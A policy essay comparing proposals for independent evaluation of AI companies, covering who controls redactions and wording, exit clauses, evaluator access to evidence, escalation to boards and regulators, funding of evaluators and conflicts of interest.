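AI companies and evaluators could adopt most of the protections in New York's pending bill by contract. Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments sets out terms for such a contract. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, lists five conditions for credible assessments. According to Transluce's *Governance*, more than 200 people have signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, a network of evaluators.

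Uma Kalkar, Rumman Chowdhury and colleagues propose a more ambitious scheme in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. New institutions would choose evaluators, pay them, check their work and settle their disputes with companies. Many of these institutions don't exist yet.

The table compares how the three proposals handle the seven powers over a finding. A dash means there is no specific rule.

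| Power | Charnock and colleagues | Kalkar and colleagues | AI Evaluator Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting facts | Company has a limited time to point out errors | Company may dispute findings with reasons; a panel can review them | — |
| Delaying | Time limit on the company's review; reports at least quarterly | Company has a defined opportunity to respond | Time limit on the redaction process |
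| Redacting | Narrow grounds; evaluator states whether cuts are material | Different readers receive different versions | Five permitted grounds |
| Rewording | Evaluator has editorial control | Company may not alter findings | Evaluator has full editorial control |
| Leaving a result out | Company may not cut a finding for being unfavourable | Evaluator records its plan before testing; company may not suppress findings | Company allows release of findings and evidence |
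| Approving | No, unless the contract has an exit clause | No | No |
| Choosing what is tested | Same access as comparable staff; company explains refusals | Evaluator plans the tests; an arbitrator settles access disputes | Same access as highly privileged staff |

METR's approach, dated 14 October 2026, is more modest. It includes the disclosure rights METR used in its November assessment of Anthropic. These rights make redactions visible but do not limit them.

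### Control of the text

Charnock and colleagues propose that a company read the report before publication and have a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions. The company could remove sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep control of the rest. The company would then publish a response that lists which recommendations it will adopt and when, and explains why it declined any others.

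In the hypothetical network-intrusion tests, the company could still ask the evaluator to replace "probably above the threshold" with "statistically consistent with a capability below the threshold". The evaluator could refuse, and the company could argue for that wording in its own response, where readers would know the opinion was the company's.

The grounds for redaction are harder to get right. Charnock and colleagues compare their limits on redaction to a list in Amodei's September essay, which would let a company cut information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. Legal privilege is worrying because a company can try to create it. Meta's guidance to its researchers suggested involving lawyers in sensitive work for that purpose. An AI company that brought lawyers into every discussion of a failed safeguard could later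 try to withhold those discussions.

The AI Evaluator Forum's list is narrower. It protects only "critical interests" in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety, and it omits legal privilege and the broad category of commercial sensitivity.

Neither proposal sets a number of days for the company's review. The Forum's time limit seems to apply only to the process of requesting cuts, so the cuts themselves could be permanent. An expiry date on cuts would be useful, because many training details lose commercial value as newer models replace old ones.

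A company might also control the evidence before the evaluator writes a draft. To prevent leaks, Charnock and colleagues suggest measures such as having lawyers review evaluators' notes, but they warn that too much control over notes could undermine the evaluator's independence. If the company's lawyers could hold back a note, they could remove a finding without redacting anything. A sensible limit would be to let the company decide where evaluators keep their notes but not what the notes contain.

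Editorial control doesn't help if the evaluator leaves out an awkward result. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator record a plan before testing, including the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence it needs. The evaluator would have to justify later changes and report planned tests separately from exploratory ones. An official with the plan could notice that the network-intrusion tests were missing from the report.

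### The exit clause

Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause because embedded assessments are voluntary. A company that admits evaluators takes legal and reputational risks that it could avoid by refusing. If it can block publication of a damaging report, it has less reason to refuse and may allow deeper access. Even when it blocks a report, it still receives the findings privately and can fix the problems.

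The clause lets a company withhold the findings the public most needs. Charnock and colleagues leave it out of their recommendations and call for guarantees that companies cannot block publication.

Suppose ten companies are considering an assessment, and evaluators would find serious problems at five of them. If companies can't withdraw before publication, four agree to take part, including one with serious problems. The public gets four reports, one of them unfavourable. If an exit clause lets companies withdraw, all ten agree, but the five with serious problems withdraw before publication. The public gets five favourable reports and five notices that an assessment took place. Six more companies learn about their weaknesses, but the public no longer gets an unfavourable report.

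How much the public loses depends on what the notices contain. If a notice states that the company used its exit clause, readers can draw their own conclusions, and a company with a mildly unfavourable report may prefer to publish it. If the notice gives only the assessment's purpose and dates, readers may take it as reassurance. METR's four-company exercise offered even less protection, since METR had agreed not to announce a company's departure. A company that insists on an exit clause should at least have to let the evaluator disclose when the company uses it.

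### Access and missing evidence

Controlling the text of the findings helps little if the evaluator never saw the important records. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure useful results now that AI companies have promised access to their operations. The distinction between access and evidence is important because an evaluator can have a desk, a company laptop and permission to talk to staff, and still lack the data needed to test a particular claim.

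Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start with the company's safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. The invented company might claim that its model completes less than 30 percent of the network-intrusion tasks even without safeguards. The evaluator would know what evidence it needed, and could report that the claim was probably false without publishing the prompts that worked. A company could make its evaluation easier to pass by claiming very little, so the evaluator would also need to be free to point out missing claims.

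Charnock and colleagues want companies to grant evaluators' requests for additional information or give them a specific reason for refusing. Kalkar and colleagues would add an arbitration authority, a neutral body whose decisions would be final and legally binding. A company that objected to a request would have to propose an alternative. If the evaluator rejected it, the authority would decide whether the alternative was good enough or the company had to grant the original request. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar procedure that lets companies offer alternative data when researchers ask for access.

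Arbitration can't produce records that don't exist. In a case Kalkar and colleagues describe, Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its algorithm. The agency failed to give the state auditor credible, complete and timely data, which impeded later audits.

Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result. The evaluator would report which tests the system passed, which it failed, and what the evaluator could not assess, so a company could no longer count missing evidence as a pass.

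However, the invented company might still prefer missing evidence to a failure. It knows that its model scored 40 percent, and it might accept "insufficient evidence" if its customers regarded that as a technicality. Kalkar and colleagues leave the consequences of a finding to regulators, courts, insurers and buyers. The rule would work much better if those groups treated an unexplained gap as a reason to postpone a release or a purchase.

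### Who receives the full report

Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and to the body that designates and oversees evaluators. A regulator or court would also get it if the company needed to take corrective action. A business that built a product on the model would get the findings relevant to its own use, without the developer's secrets. Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymous results combined from many evaluations. The public would get some of these combined results and a structured statement of each evaluation's scope, overall result and limitations.

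Charnock and colleagues propose telling the public much more. They recommend the most open of their four levels of disclosure, a detailed report with the evaluator's evidence and reasoning. They accept that such a report takes longer to review and is more likely to expose secrets. Unlike a summary, it lets readers distinguish well-supported conclusions from tentative ones.

Charnock and colleagues propose escalating serious findings in stages. The evaluator would first report to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually some to a government body if the company's governance failed. METR's report on its March exercise at Anthropic describes no formal escalation process, although Anthropic fixed one monitoring bug less than 24 hours after METR found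 it.

The main weakness is that someone has to decide when a concern is serious enough to escalate, and Charnock and colleagues do not specify the criteria. An executive who receives the finding first may also have reasons to play it down. The AI Evaluator Forum avoids both problems by asking for "prompt and unfiltered communication" between evaluators and boards. In the invented case, the evaluator could send its original sentence to the board member before the vote, without first having to show that the company had mishandled it.

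### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator with full control of its text may still soften it to win the next contract. Kalkar and colleagues compare today's evaluation market to the credit rating market before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

One proposal is a compulsory shared fund. AI companies would pay fees on a sliding scale, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would bid by submitting assessment plans. A company could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay for completed stages of work and would not see the findings.

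The scheme resembles the Gujarat experiment in several ways, including assigned auditors, central payment and checks on a random sample of work. That makes it more promising than pooled payment alone. Good evaluators would also be more likely to get future assignments, though the proposal has no direct bonus for accuracy.

A voluntary fund would be much weaker. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Oversight Board that Meta set up to hear appeals about its content decisions. Meta gave the board's trust $130 million to cover its first six years, and the trust, rather than Meta, holds the members' contracts. But the board still depends on Meta for further money.

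The AI Evaluator Forum relies more on rules about conflicts of interest. Under these rules, companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or tie rewards to their findings. Accenture would have difficulty meeting the second condition as an evaluator of Anthropic because it uses Claude Code heavily.

Some critics think the Forum's own members are too close to the industry. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points to shared donors and to people who move between companies and evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that the employment check in AEF-1, a more detailed standard the Forum published in December 2025, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the standard can't stop companies from using future access to pressure evaluators.

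These are good reasons to add waiting periods before evaluators can take company jobs, which Charnock and colleagues also suggest. These reasons don't weaken the case for the Forum's rules on editorial control and redaction, which would protect an evaluator with no industry ties just as well.

### When the key figure reveals training compute

The proposals are easiest to compare in a case where a secret is also important evidence. Suppose the hypothetical model's score on the network-intrusion tasks rose from 10 to 40 percent after the company used ten times as much computing power for training, and the company plans to use three times as much again for the next model.

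If every tenfold increase adds 30 percentage points, a threefold increase adds 30 × log₁₀ 3, or about 14 points. The next model would then complete about 54 percent of the tasks. Two models are too few to establish a trend, so the evaluator writes only that the next model could complete more than half. The computing figures are the main evidence for this warning, but they are also a trade secret.

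The table shows what each audience would probably receive under each proposal if the company wanted the computing figures cut. A dash means the audience has no confirmed right to receive anything.

| Proposal | The public | The board | A regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues | The scores and the warning, with a note that the missing figures are material | The full finding, if it is serious or unresolved | At first nothing; later a largely unredacted report if the company's governance fails |
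| Kalkar and colleagues | The overall result and its limitations | The full report, if executives pass on the company's copy | The full report, if the company has to take corrective action |
| AI Evaluator Forum | The scores and the warning; the figures too, unless a permitted ground covers them | Whatever the evaluator needs to tell it | — |
| METR's terms at Anthropic | The warning, and whether it depends on redacted evidence | — | — |

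Under the first proposal, members of the public could read the warning and would know they had not seen the main evidence for it. Under the second, they might not learn about the next model, because the statement covers only the version the evaluator tested. If the regulator received the full report, it could ask when the company expected to have the extra computing power and what safeguards would be ready by then.

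The wording of the warning also affects how much it reveals. If the evaluator published 10, 40 and 54 percent, a rival who guessed the formula could work out that the planned increase in computing power was roughly the square root of the last one, though not the size of either increase. Writing "more than half" instead of "54 percent" would reveal less and better reflect the uncertainty.

The company might argue for removing even this warning, because it reveals that a larger training run is coming. It is unclear who would settle that dispute. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing unresolved disagreements, which is difficult when the disagreement is about a secret. Kalkar and colleagues define their arbitration authority broadly enough to hear such a dispute, but they discuss its role only in disputes over access. An arbitrator who could read the figures and rule on the public wording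 could settle it.

### Refusals, leaks and mistakes

A serious objection to a voluntary scheme is that companies may refuse these terms, and the most secretive company could stay out while more open ones took the criticism. But Anthropic has already given up its veto over METR's reports, and OpenAI has given Transluce editorial control, so companies seem able to accept evaluators having control of the wording.

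Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that direct reports to government may be difficult to arrange while assessments remain voluntary. Kalkar and colleagues would make participation compulsory where the risk justified it, but legislators would first have to create the scheme.

Leaks are also a danger. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident, but it described both as near misses and increased its spending on security.

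In an earlier paper on access for dangerous capability tests, Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who assess several companies could also inadvertently pass on what they learn. They consider leaks unlikely and recommend safeguards such as accounts that expire automatically. With strict enough rules, including a waiting period before joining a competitor, an evaluator might pose less risk than an employee who could move to a rival the next day.

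Secrets can also get out through court orders. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI company could face a similar order. The contract can require evaluators to warn the company of such a demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court for confidential treatment, though the court may refuse.

Companies are right that evaluators make mistakes, as METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 showed, but a company can point out an error without having the power to block the report. Kalkar and colleagues propose that disputes the two sides can't settle go to a panel of other qualified evaluators who had no part in the original work. They model the panel on a British procedure in which the financial regulator can require an independent expert to review a firm.

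Because the shared fund would pay for the panel, companies might contest every unfavourable finding at no extra cost. Kalkar and colleagues would release the money only for a documented reason. A company that lost repeatedly could also pay part of the cost, although too high a charge might discourage justified complaints.

### Slow disputes and captured regulators

Arbitration takes time, and leading AI companies release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. If an access dispute took three weeks and a review of the findings took another five, the invented company could replace its model before the evaluator published anything. A company that expected an unfavourable report would then have a reason to start a dispute.

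One remedy is to publish the undisputed findings on time and mark the rest as contested. Kalkar and colleagues already want unresolved issues to stay visible in the assessment record. If the dispute is about access, the evaluator could report "insufficient evidence" at the deadline and update the result later. A company that caused the delay would then lack a clean result, which would hurt it if its customers and regulators took the missing evidence seriously.

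Regulators can also be captured by the companies they oversee or by politicians. NIST's unpublished red-teaming study suggests that a public body may withhold an awkward finding. Kalkar and colleagues try to reduce the danger by dividing power among separate institutions. The body that designates evaluators wouldn't conduct evaluations, and neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the fund. They also suggest that the designating body could be independent of government, to protect it from political pressure.

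Separate institutions may still hire from the same small group of people. Kalkar and colleagues cite concerns that evaluators and company staff share social networks and similar ideas about AI risk. They acknowledge that political and ideological conflicts are harder to detect than financial ones. The AI Evaluator Forum partly addresses this by asking companies to give access to several evaluators with different expertise, and to let them disclose where they disagree with one another and with company employees.

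A detailed public report would also limit the damage a captured regulator could do. If the regulator in the invented case received the computing figures and did nothing, the public would still have the 40 percent score, the warning about the next model and the evaluator's statement that important evidence was missing. A journalist or legislator could use that information to ask what the regulator had read and why it had not acted.
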